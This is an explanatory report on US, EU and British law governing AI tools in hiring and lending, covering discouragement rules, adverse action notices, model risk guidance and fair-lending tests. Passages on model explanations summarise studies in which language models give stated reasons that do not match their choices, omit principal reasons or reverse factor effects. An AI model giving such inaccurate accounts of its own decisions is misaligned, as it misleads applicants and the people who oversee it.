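California regulates automated hiring through its existing discrimination law. Regulations from its Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, apply to any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making". They cover a model that recommends candidates, and almost certainly one that summarises their résumés for a recruiter. If a vendor screens applicants for an employer, the regulations also treat it as the employer's agent, which is what the plaintiffs in *Mobley* say Workday is.

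California does not require employers to test their tools, but a court can consider whether they did. The regulations list the quality, scope, date and results of any testing as relevant, along with the employer's response to the results. An employer can therefore be helped by thorough testing and hurt by poor testing or none. Employers must also keep data from these tools for four years.

California's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decisions, which impose duties from 1 January 2027. They cover lending and employment, but only where technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The rules would usually not apply if a recruiter or loan officer properly reviews a model's recommendation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed more AI rules for employers in 2026. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes limits on how employers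 use AI to dismiss and monitor workers, but no new tests for hiring tools.

Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has banned the use of AI that has discriminatory effects in employment. Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024) lists the traits the Act already protected, which include race, sex, age, military status, citizenship status and order of protection status. The amendment defines AI to include systems that generate content or recommendations, so it also covers summaries. Employers must disclose that they use AI in these decisions and may not use postcodes as proxies for protected traits, but they don't have to test the AI.

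The AI amendment contains no explicit business necessity defence for discriminatory effects. The Civil Rights Safeguard Act will provide one from June 2027, but for "criteria or methods" in general, and an employer would presumably argue that using an AI tool is such a method. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *SB3777* (2026) says the Act confirms a standard that employers have used for more than 50 years, which supports that argument.

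### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on "high-risk" AI in 2024. The legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*), then repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

The new law is due to apply to decisions from 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says that date depends on the state attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could also delay the law.

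Colorado's 2024 law would have required firms to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Its replacement, SB 26-189, drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the remaining duties as notice, record-keeping and human review. Lenders and employers must make disclosures about adverse outcomes, which include worse prices or pay as well as rejections. These duties may help a rejected applicant learn that software played a part, but they will not show whether it treated groups differently.

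The law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision. A recommendation that a loan officer normally follows should meet this test. It is less clear whether a summary does, because an omission can decide an application, yet the lender may see the summary as a way of organising the file.

### Can the federal government override these laws?

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through Congress and the courts. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On 11 December 2025 the president signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 law, claiming it could force AI models to produce false results to avoid disparities. In March 2026 the White House proposed legislation.

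An executive order cannot cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and neither had overridden state AI law by June 2026, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026). Still, the law firm Skadden thinks Colorado probably narrowed its law in response to federal developments.

A federal ban on state AI laws would threaten New York City's audits and Colorado's notices more than it would threaten general rules on disparate impact. The Illinois credit provisions and the Massachusetts ban on unfair practices, for example, do not mention AI. Those rules face a different threat from Executive Order 14281, the 2025 order against disparate impact, which told the attorney general to consider whether federal law or the Constitution overrides state disparate impact laws. The Mortgage Bankers Association is already asking a court in New Jersey to decide that question.

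## What may a model say to a loan applicant, and what must be explained?

Regulation B covers a lender's statements as well as its credit decisions. It restricts statements that discourage people from applying and requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Lenders can now use a language model to write both kinds of text.

### When does a chatbot discourage an application?

The Federal Reserve introduced the ban on discouragement in 1975 because the ECOA itself protects only people who apply for credit. The CFPB explains that without the ban, a lender could put up a sign offering credit only to people under 65, and those who stayed away would arguably have no claim. The Seventh Circuit upheld the ban in 2024.

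Until 21 July 2026, a lender could not make a statement that "would discourage on a prohibited basis a reasonable person" from applying. The official commentary extended this to "acts or practices", and to advertising that merely implied a preference. The 2026 rule narrows the ban in three ways:

- Only words and images count. Decisions about where to open branches or advertise do not.
- The lender must direct the statement at the people it discourages. Encouraging one group cannot discourage others who were not meant to receive the message.
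- The lender must know, or be in a position where it should know, that the statement would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic.

A chatbot's replies are written words, so they can still break the rule. The table applies both versions of the rule to three replies about a personal loan.

| Chatbot's reply | Old rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
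| "This loan is really meant for younger borrowers", to a customer who has mentioned being retired | Prohibited | Prohibited if the lender should have known how a reasonable person would take it |
| "You can apply, but many people are refused", more often to customers with Hispanic surnames | Arguably prohibited as a practice | Probably not covered |
| A suggestion to take a more expensive loan, more often to women | Arguably prohibited if it put them off the cheaper loan | Probably not covered, unless the reply links the suggestion to sex |

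The customer cannot tell from the lukewarm reply that her surname played a part. The pattern appears only when someone compares many conversations, and one commenter warned the CFPB that its changes would rule out such comparisons. If the customer has already asked for credit or has a loan with the lender, the general ban on disparate treatment protects her, although she may struggle to prove intent if nobody chose to treat surnames differently. If she only asked a general question and left, she may not count as an applicant.

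Consumer groups also raised the problem of steering. The CFPB answered that the "knows or should know" standard "sufficiently addresses the risk". This answer is unconvincing, because a lender can suggest a more expensive loan to a woman without indicating that her sex is the reason, however much the lender knows.

It is less clear whether a sentence a model composes counts as the lender's own statement. Regulation B forbids a creditor to "make" such statements but does not specify who must write the words. Its examples of prohibited statements still include interview scripts that discourage applications, and a prompt telling a chatbot how to answer customers is much like a script. A sentence the model improvises is harder to classify. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the new rule as focusing on intentional communication, so a lender could argue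 that it cannot intend a sentence that none of its staff wrote.

The rule's wording requires less than intent, though. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to limit the ban to actual knowledge, and it refused, writing that a creditor "cannot feign ignorance of the statement's effect". Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* likewise says the test depends on what the creditor knows its statement would do. Any lender that read the sentence about younger borrowers would know its effect. A lender's best defence would be that it hadn't read the sentence, but that defence weakens once a customer complains, or if the lender stores transcripts and never reviews them. The CFPB leaves such disputes to whoever decides the facts of the case.

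Only an "aggrieved applicant" can bring a private suit under the ECOA. If a chatbot's answer discourages someone from applying, that person may therefore depend on a federal agency or a state attorney general to enforce the rule.

### What must a refusal notice contain?

A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice, which gives the main reasons or tells the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must be specific and, according to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a main reason. The lender need not explain how each factor affected the application. The official commentary advises against giving more than four reasons but sets no fixed number.

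Neither the statute nor the regulation clearly defines a "principal reason", as *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out. The commentary suggests two methods for scoring systems. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and an applicant scores 75:

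| Factor | Applicant | Average, barely passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Outstanding debt | 25 | 30 | 5 | 37 | 12 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 22 | 12 | 20 | 10 |

If the notice gives two reasons, the first method selects credit history length and payment history, while the second selects payment history and debt. Both pairs are accurate, but the methods measure different things about the same refusal.

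The CFPB applied the duty to complex algorithms in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it said that lenders could not excuse a failure to give reasons by saying their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", as the law firm Krieg DeVault recounts. In Circular 2023-03, it added that a checkbox on its sample form cannot replace the actual reason. Massachusetts made much the same complaint about Earnest's rejection letters.

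The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, among 67 documents that included a 2024 circular on steering by digital intermediaries. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying the claims of AI agents, still treats the 2023 circular as current. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the CFPB cited a general policy against issuing guidance and did not question the documents' conclusions. The duty to give specific, accurate reasons comes from the ECOA and Regulation B, so it still applies to a lender that uses a language model.

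### Can a model report its own reasons?

If a lender asks a language model why it recommended refusing a loan, the model generates its answer like any other text, not from a record of the computation behind the recommendation. If the applicant's file shows high debts and a foreign surname, "debts too high for income" will sound reasonable whether or not the debts affected the recommendation. An applicant given that explanation would have no reason to suspect that the surname affected it.

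One way to test a stated reason is to remove the problem it names and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with quiz questions instead of loans. A model read short profiles of several candidates (films, for example), chose one, and said what was missing from the profile of one it had rejected. Rastogi then added either a sentence supplying the missing fact or, as a control, an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and repeated the question.

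In some cases, the model chose the rejected candidate after one addition to the profile but not after the other. With three small models and four candidates, the addition that worked was the missing fact 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. This suggests that the stated reasons had some connection to the choices. But the effect was not statistically significant with three other models, or with the original three when there were six candidates. About 32% of the specific complaints were plainly false, because the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing. A similar error in lending would be to refuse someone for lack of proof of income when the payslips are in the file. Larger models may do better, but a lender would have to test its own model on loan files to find out.

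### When the wording changes the outcome

A reason that mentions only facts is incomplete if the same facts in different words would have produced a different result. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured how often this happens with consumers' complaints to financial companies. Two models, told to preserve every fact, each rewrote complaints from the CFPB's public database in 36 styles that combined different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, then chose among no action, a correction without payment, and money. The main test used 1,000 complaints and 72,000 rewrites.

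Styles associated with older, college-educated and better-off people led to slightly more generous outcomes. No group's chance of receiving money differed from its comparison group's by more than half a percentage point. The largest gap, for education with GPT-4o-mini, gave an adverse impact ratio of about 0.95. The ECOA covers age but not education or social class, so the education gap would matter legally only if it correlated with a protected characteristic.

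Individual results varied more. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini and about 3% with Jev. These percentages look low partly because the models rarely awarded money. GPT-5-mini did so in 11.4% of cases. When one version of a complaint won money from it, another version would therefore have won nothing about 28% of the time:

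$$\frac{6.3\% / 2}{11.4\%} \approx 0.28.$$

The models did respond to the substance of complaints. Adding or removing important facts had an effect on the outcome at least 49 times as large as the largest style effect. Some rewrites accidentally altered facts. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites and flagged important changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them, but the inconsistency remained among those that passed.

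Priest then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social-class gap by 87%, but it reversed Jev's age and education gaps. Neither model's individual decisions became clearly more consistent. All the styles were synthetic, and Priest did not test dialect, race, sex or English as a second language. The study therefore provides little evidence about the earlier example of a lender whose model marks down applicants for clumsy English.

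### Computing the reasons instead

A lender can avoid relying on a language model's account of its own decision by using the hybrid design mentioned earlier, in which the language model only extracts facts and a conventional scoring model decides. Software then computes the reasons from the scoring model. A simple scorecard needs only the subtraction shown above. For more complex models, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses a method that divides the difference in estimated default risk between the applicant, $x$, and a reference applicant, $x^*$, among the inputs:

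$$p(x) - p(x^*) = \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n.$$

Suppose the reference applicant has a 5% risk of default. Higher debt alone would raise it to 9%, missed payments alone to 11%, and both together to 21%. Debt adds 4 points if the software changes debt first and 10 if it changes missed payments first, an average of 7. Missed payments add 6 points if changed first and 12 if changed second, an average of 9. The two averages add up to the whole 16-point difference, and missed payments become the main reason.

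These reasons come from the model that made the decision, but they still depend on the choice of reference applicant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard tests of whether a reason matches a model's behaviour can also disagree. For example, a model might refuse anyone with either high debt or a missed payment. If an applicant has both, a notice that cites only the debt passes a test of sufficiency, because high debt alone leads to refusal, but fails a test of comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse the applicant without the debt. The notice should give both reasons, because Regulation B does not let lenders leave out a principal reason.

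Language models often leave out reasons for a refusal, even when they are given the complete rules. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, asked 20 models to explain refusals under fixed rules for public benefits and computer access. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. A model mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets in response, it would be refused again.

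Of 17,859 explanations that fully stated a true reason, 37% cited nothing the person could change to get a different decision. The five most advanced models did much better, covering enough reasons in 92% to 99% of refusals that had several. But most models that reasoned before answering, including these five, fell below 80% in at least some tests with four or more independent reasons. A lender that lets a model write its notices should therefore give it the full list of computed reasons and check that each notice includes them all.

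A model can also get a computed reason backwards. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a scoring system from 32,581 loan applications and had a small language model, phi-2, explain the four strongest factors in each decision in plain English. In one case they audited, phi-2 wrote that three of the four factors increased the risk, when the computed values showed that they reduced it. This is a single error by an old model. In a better example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the length of the loan as the main reason for a refusal and explains that the applicant's credit history helped. A lender can't tell from fluent writing whether an explanation matches the computed reasons, so Pratama and Tseng recommend checking the text after the model writes it. Lenders could avoid the problem by using a fixed sentence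 for each computed reason.

Neither precaution catches mistakes in the extracted facts. If the language model misses a payroll deposit, the notice may accurately give low income as the scoring model's reason for the refusal, even though the applicant earns enough. The design also fails if the language model extracts opinions as well as facts. If it rates an applicant's explanation of a gap in income as "weak" and the scoring model uses that rating, the software can identify the rating as a reason for the refusal but cannot show what made the explanation weak.

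## How do supervisors and banks test these systems?

US supervisors expect a bank to check that its models work, a practice they call model risk management. Staff who did not build a model examine its logic and data before the bank relies on it (validation), and later compare its predictions with what happened (monitoring). If a scorecard predicts that 5% of borrowers will default and 9% do, the bank should find out why. The main purpose of these checks is to protect the bank from losses, so lenders also run fair-lending programmes, which test models for discrimination. In 2025 and 2026 federal supervisors relaxed their expectations for both model risk management and fair-lending testing.

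### The 2026 guidance on model risk

On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011 on model risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve issued the same guidance as SR 26-2. The table draws on the comparison in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

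| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Only complex methods, not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Which banks | No size threshold, until the FDIC set one of $1 billion in 2017 | Mainly banks with assets above $30 billion |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No set interval; more important models need closer oversight |
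| Models from vendors | Obtain evidence of how the vendor built the model, validate it independently, plan for disruption | Understand the model and monitor its results |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

The regulators left generative AI and agentic AI (AI that takes actions, such as moving money, with little supervision) out of the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore doesn't cover language models, though it does cover scorecards and other kinds of machine learning. In the hybrid design from the previous section, it applies to the scoring model but not to the language model that extracts the facts. To validate the scoring model properly, though, a bank should check where the model's inputs come from, which may mean examining the language model too.

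Commentators read this exclusion in two ways. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that language models are not exempt from oversight, because the regulators recommend that banks apply their general risk management to anything the guidance leaves out. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks must still deal with the risks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* instead emphasises that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

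These readings are compatible because the ECOA applies to a language model whether or not the guidance does, and regulators can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. But the guidance doesn't tell a bank how to validate a language model, and it isn't binding even for the models it covers. The OCC promised that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says only that non-compliance "alone" will not, which leaves examiners slightly more room to criticize a bank.

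In April the regulators also said they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. The request was still planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and there was no sign of it by early December. Examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

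On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions and customer service, and applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. It bases risk on the consequences of a mistake, not on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners should apply this with care in lending, because an internal summary that omits a key fact can lead a bank to refuse someone a loan.

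The OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It does address two features of language models that the 2011 guidance didn't account for: the same input can produce different outputs, and a vendor may update the model continuously. Banks may adapt the scope and frequency of their checks to both.

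State regulators are also preparing to examine AI. They supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

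### What federal examiners no longer look for

Regulators can enforce lending law through examinations, a tool that employment law mostly lacks. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Fair Lending Model* that bank examiners inspect lenders routinely, while the EEOC usually waits for a complaint. Examiners could therefore find a disparity that no applicant knew about and tell the lender to deal with it.

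In July 2025, the OCC told its examiners to stop examining for disparate impact and not to request or review a bank's own disparate impact analysis. The FDIC made a similar change in August. The CFPB had already told its staff in April 2025 not to pursue bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence", which Black and colleagues say essentially ended its reviews of potential disparate impact. The OCC (2025) also dropped its requirement that examiners assess fair-lending risk at community banks in every examination cycle, effective January 2026.

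Federal examiners still look for disparate treatment. They can compare similar files, as in the 2009 manual's example of the two couples, and ask the loan officer to explain any difference. This works less well for a language model, because its explanation may have little to do with how it reached its recommendation. The best evidence of a problem may be a gap in outcomes between groups across thousands of files, but the CFPB will no longer act on such a gap alone.

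### A fair-lending programme, step by step

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside specialists and regulators about how lenders test their models. The interviews mostly cover practice just before the federal retreat, and nobody from a smaller institution took part. Everyone who worked for a lender covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated compliance team.

A new model first gets a risk rating. The more directly its output affects customers, the more tests it must pass, so models that approve or price loans get the closest attention.

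The team then reviews the model's inputs. It asks whether each variable has an obvious connection to creditworthiness and calculates how closely the variable tracks a protected characteristic. Some lenders ban variables on a red list, investigate those on a yellow list and accept those on a green list.

For the riskiest models, the team next measures disparities in the results, often with the adverse impact ratio or the standardised mean difference. Lenders differ on how large a gap must be before they respond. One lender compares the default rate its model predicts for each group with that group's past default rate, and considers the model low-risk if the predictions don't widen the historical gap. This comparison can show whether the model is accurate for each group, but not whether another model would be equally accurate with a smaller disparity. Another lender often skips statistical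 tests for models that use ordinary credit data. According to one engineer, testing mostly covers race and sex, although the ECOA protects several other characteristics.

If the gap is large enough, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative. The usual method is "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one input, retrains the model, measures the gap again, and repeats this for each input. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the original's.

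Other lenders accept no loss of performance in exchange for a fairer model. One outside specialist described model builders who would reject a fairer model that scored 0.49 instead of 0.50 on a measure of how well it separates borrowers who default from those who repay. The specialist also noted that lenders may let performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining a model. If a lender tolerates that decline as a model ages, it is hard to see why a similar loss should rule out a fairer one.

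Business executives make the final decision, and they can reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. The team often prepares a memo for examiners that lists the model's variables, performance and test results. The memo also describes any alternatives and explains why the lender did or did not adopt them. Several participants thought this work served more to defend the model than to improve it.

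Many lenders also keep data on race away from the people who build models, to avoid claims of disparate treatment. Some builders can't see the test results either. One engineer said they would be told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its builders a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can use it, because they could effectively work out the hidden data by testing many versions of a model.

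Participants said examinations motivated this work more than lawsuits did. A lawyer at one lender said it would not review its models at all without the legal risk, and that it searched for alternatives mainly to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam". If that attitude is typical, the federal changes have removed the strongest reason to test for disparate impact. Consistent with this, BLDS and SolasAI, the testing companies suing the CFPB, claim they have lost work. Mortgage lenders still have a reason to test, since borrowers can sue under the Fair Housing Act.

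### Estimating race from a name and address

A lender needs to know its applicants' race to calculate an adverse impact ratio for race. Mortgage lenders must ask, although applicants can decline to answer. For most other loans, Regulation B generally forbids asking. Many lenders therefore estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which a CFPB white paper encouraged them to adopt, according to Black and colleagues.

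The method starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, taken from census data, and then adjusts for the applicant's neighbourhood. For each racial group $r$,

$$P(r \mid \text{surname, area}) \propto P(r \mid \text{surname}) \times \frac{P(r \mid \text{area})}{P(r)},$$

where $P(r \mid \text{area})$ is the group's share of the neighbourhood and $P(r)$ is its share of the country. The lender then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. The table works through an example with invented figures.

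| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of the neighbourhood | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Share of the country | 60% | 12% | 28% |
| Surname share × neighbourhood share ÷ country share | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Estimated probability | 16% | 82% | 2% |

This estimate suggests that the applicant is probably black. For someone with the same surname in a neighbourhood that is 90% white, 4% black and 6% other, the estimated probability of being black would be only 10%. The method is therefore prone to misclassifying black people in mostly white areas and white people in mostly black ones. Surnames taken through marriage can also cause errors.

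These errors can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is. The medium-sized lender from the earlier section approved 184 of 400 protected applicants (46%) and 600 of 1,000 others (60%), a ratio of 0.77. If the estimates wrongly placed 100 applicants from each group in the other, and those applicants were approved at the typical rates for their true groups, the measured rates would be 49.5% and 58.6%. The ratio would rise to 0.84, and the lender would appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

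But misclassified people may not be typical. For instance, the protected applicants in mostly white areas may have higher incomes. If the lender approved 58 of the 100 misclassified protected applicants but only 45 of the 100 misclassified comparison applicants, the measured ratio would fall to 0.70.

A language model creates a further problem because it may see the same names and addresses that the lender uses to estimate race. If the model treats applicants worse when they seem to be black, it will tend to make the same mistakes as the estimate, so the measured gap will probably be larger than the gap between the actual racial groups. The measured gap would still show that the model penalises certain names and neighbourhoods, but it would not show how much harm each racial group suffers.

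The method also can't identify most other protected groups. One participant told Black and colleagues that data on disability is much harder to collect.

### Can a lender keep its test results private?

A lender that tests itself may produce evidence for people who want to sue it. In 1996 Congress added a privilege to the ECOA to reduce this risk. Under Regulation B, applicants and government agencies can't obtain or use the results of a lender's self-test in ECOA cases if it meets four conditions:

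- The lender conducts the test voluntarily.
- It designs and uses the test specifically to check its compliance with the ECOA.
- The test creates information that the lender could not get from its loan files or other credit records.
- The lender takes appropriate corrective action if the test shows that a violation probably occurred.

A lender can ask applicants about their race for a self-test if it tells them why it is asking and that they don't have to answer. It loses the legal privilege for the results if it voluntarily discloses them or uses them to defend itself.

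Statistical analysis of past applications doesn't qualify for the self-test privilege, because the information comes from existing files. Most of the disparity measurement in a fair-lending programme therefore isn't privileged. The official commentary's main example of a self-test is a lender's use of fictitious applicants, with or without matched pairs.

A paired test of a language model works in much the same way. The lender writes two fictional applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and no loan file contains the model's responses. No court seems to have ruled on such a test, but it fits the regulation well. It is less clear whether a test qualifies if the lender changes the names on real applications. The model's responses would still be new, but a plaintiff could argue that the test relies on existing files.

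The privilege belongs to the lender, which can hire an outside firm to run the test, but it probably doesn't cover tests that a vendor runs on its own product before selling it. Earnest's yearly tests probably don't qualify either, because its settlement with Massachusetts requires them. The privilege also applies only to cases under the ECOA, so it may not help a lender facing a claim under the new Illinois credit law. That lender might have to rely on attorney-client privilege, as Workday did.

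If a paired test shows that a surname changes the model's recommendations, the lender has to look for the cause and correct the problem to keep the privilege. Removing names from the prompt might be enough, but the lender would have to run the test again to find out.

### Which steps work for a language model?

| Step | Scorecard | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the risk | Consider how directly the output affects customers | Works, if the lender also counts summaries and extracted facts |
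| Review the inputs | Check each variable | Breaks down when the prompt contains whole documents |
| Measure disparities | Compare results between groups | Works, if the lender stores each output and the model version |
| Search for alternatives | Remove an input and retrain | Works only in part, because the lender often can't retrain a vendor's model |
| Keep race from the model's builders | Withhold the data | Offers little protection, because the model can infer race from the documents |
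| Sign off | Approve the model and review it later | Works only until the vendor changes the model or the lender changes the prompt |

The input review is the hardest to adapt. A bank can list the documents that go into a prompt, but it can't sort every phrase an applicant might write into red, yellow and green. It could restrict the language model to extracting specified facts, then review those facts as it would the variables in a scorecard. That would restore much of the old process, though the bank would have to test whether the model extracts facts less accurately for some groups.

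Drop-one analysis is easier in one respect with a language model, because the lender can delete a document from the prompt and rerun the same applications without retraining. But the same information may remain in another document. Several participants told Black and colleagues that the method was already inadequate for complex machine-learning models.

Measuring disparities before launch also takes more work with a language model. A bank can test a new scorecard on the stored variables from past applications, but to test a language model it needs the original documents. If the model's output is partly random, the bank should run each application through it several times, especially the borderline ones.

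Paired tests are much more useful for language models than for scorecards, which normally ignore names. To test human loan officers this way, a lender has to train people to pose as applicants, but it can send a language model thousands of matched applications at little cost. These tests cover only the model's output, so if a loan officer makes the final decision, the lender also needs to check whether the officer follows the model's recommendations equally often for each group.

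## How do European Union and British rules differ?

European Union and British law use the term "indirect discrimination" for disparate impact. Both ban it by legislation that covers lenders as well as employers, so the US dispute over whether credit law covers unintended effects does not arise there. Britain took its test from EU law before leaving the EU, and the wording is still very similar. The two systems differ more in whom they protect and in what a firm must do before anyone complains. The EU has a detailed law on AI, while British regulators apply general rules.

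### How EU law defines indirect discrimination

Under the EU's equality directives, a neutral rule or practice is indirect discrimination if it would put people who share a protected characteristic at a "particular disadvantage" compared with others. A firm can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are "appropriate and necessary". A practice isn't necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim, so the firm has to address alternatives as part of its defence, whereas in the US three-step test the plaintiff has to address them.

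EU law has no four-fifths rule. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British law that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years' service. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, doubted that this gap was large enough to show indirect discrimination, but said that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for years. *CHEZ* (2015) concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that had installed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read. The Court held that a "particular" disadvantage need not be an especially serious one.

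It must fall on an identifiable group, though. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a Danish citizen applying for a car loan for extra proof of identity because he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Court found no ethnic discrimination, because a person's country of birth doesn't by itself identify an ethnic group. This could defeat some claims against the lender in the earlier example, whose model marks down people who seem to have learned the language as adults. An applicant would have to show that the model harms a particular ethnic group, such as people of Turkish origin, and not just immigrants in general.

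Claimants need only establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The firm must then prove that it did not discriminate. In *Danfoss* (1989), men at a Danish company earned 6.85% more than women on average, and employees couldn't tell how the company had calculated their pay. The European Court of Justice put the burden of proof on the employer because its pay system lacked transparency. A lender that can't explain how its language model scores applications may bear the same burden.

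Claimants still need a figure to start with, and firms don't have to supply it. In *Meister* (2012), a German company twice rejected a software developer of Russian origin and wouldn't tell her whether it had hired someone else. The Court held that she had no right to know, but that a national court could count the company's refusal against it.

### Whom the rules protect

EU protection is narrower in services than at work, because each directive has its own scope. Britain covers both in the Equality Act 2010.

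| Characteristic | EU, employment | EU, credit | Britain, employment | Britain, credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion, disability, sexual orientation | Yes | Consumer credit only | Yes | Yes |
| Age | Yes | Consumer credit only | Yes | Largely exempt |
| Nationality | EU citizens, under separate rules | Mainly consumer credit | Yes | Yes |

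The "consumer credit" entries come from a new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. It bars lenders from setting conditions that discriminate against legal residents of the EU because of nationality, place of residence or any ground in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Those grounds include language, which could help an applicant who is refused a loan because of clumsy prose. Lenders may still set different conditions if objective criteria justify them. The directive doesn't define indirect discrimination, so courts will have to decide how far it covers unintended effects.

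The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including car loans and credit cards, but not mortgages. EU protection is therefore broader for car loans than for home loans, whereas US federal protection has been broader for home loans since July 2026.

National law can go further than the directives. In 2018 Finland's discrimination tribunal ruled against the lender Svea Ekonomi, which had scored a male applicant using statistics about his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence without considering his income. The lender would have approved him if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

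The largest gap in British discrimination law concerns age. A financial firm may treat people differently by age, as long as any risk assessment uses relevant information from a source it can reasonably rely on. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is stricter about age.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" systems whether or not they have harmed anyone. These include systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or assess people's creditworthiness. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes an exception to the creditworthiness category for fraud detection. The high-risk list does not cover loans to companies, whereas the ECOA covers business loans.

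Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a score that supports a decision on a mortgage or consumer loan. Hiring tools also count if they materially influence the outcome, according to Angene (2026) in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. A chatbot that helps people complete a loan application is not high-risk, even if it tells them how their answers affect their chances. The Act's separate duty to disclose chatbots to customers has applied since August 2026, according to Clancy (2026) in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

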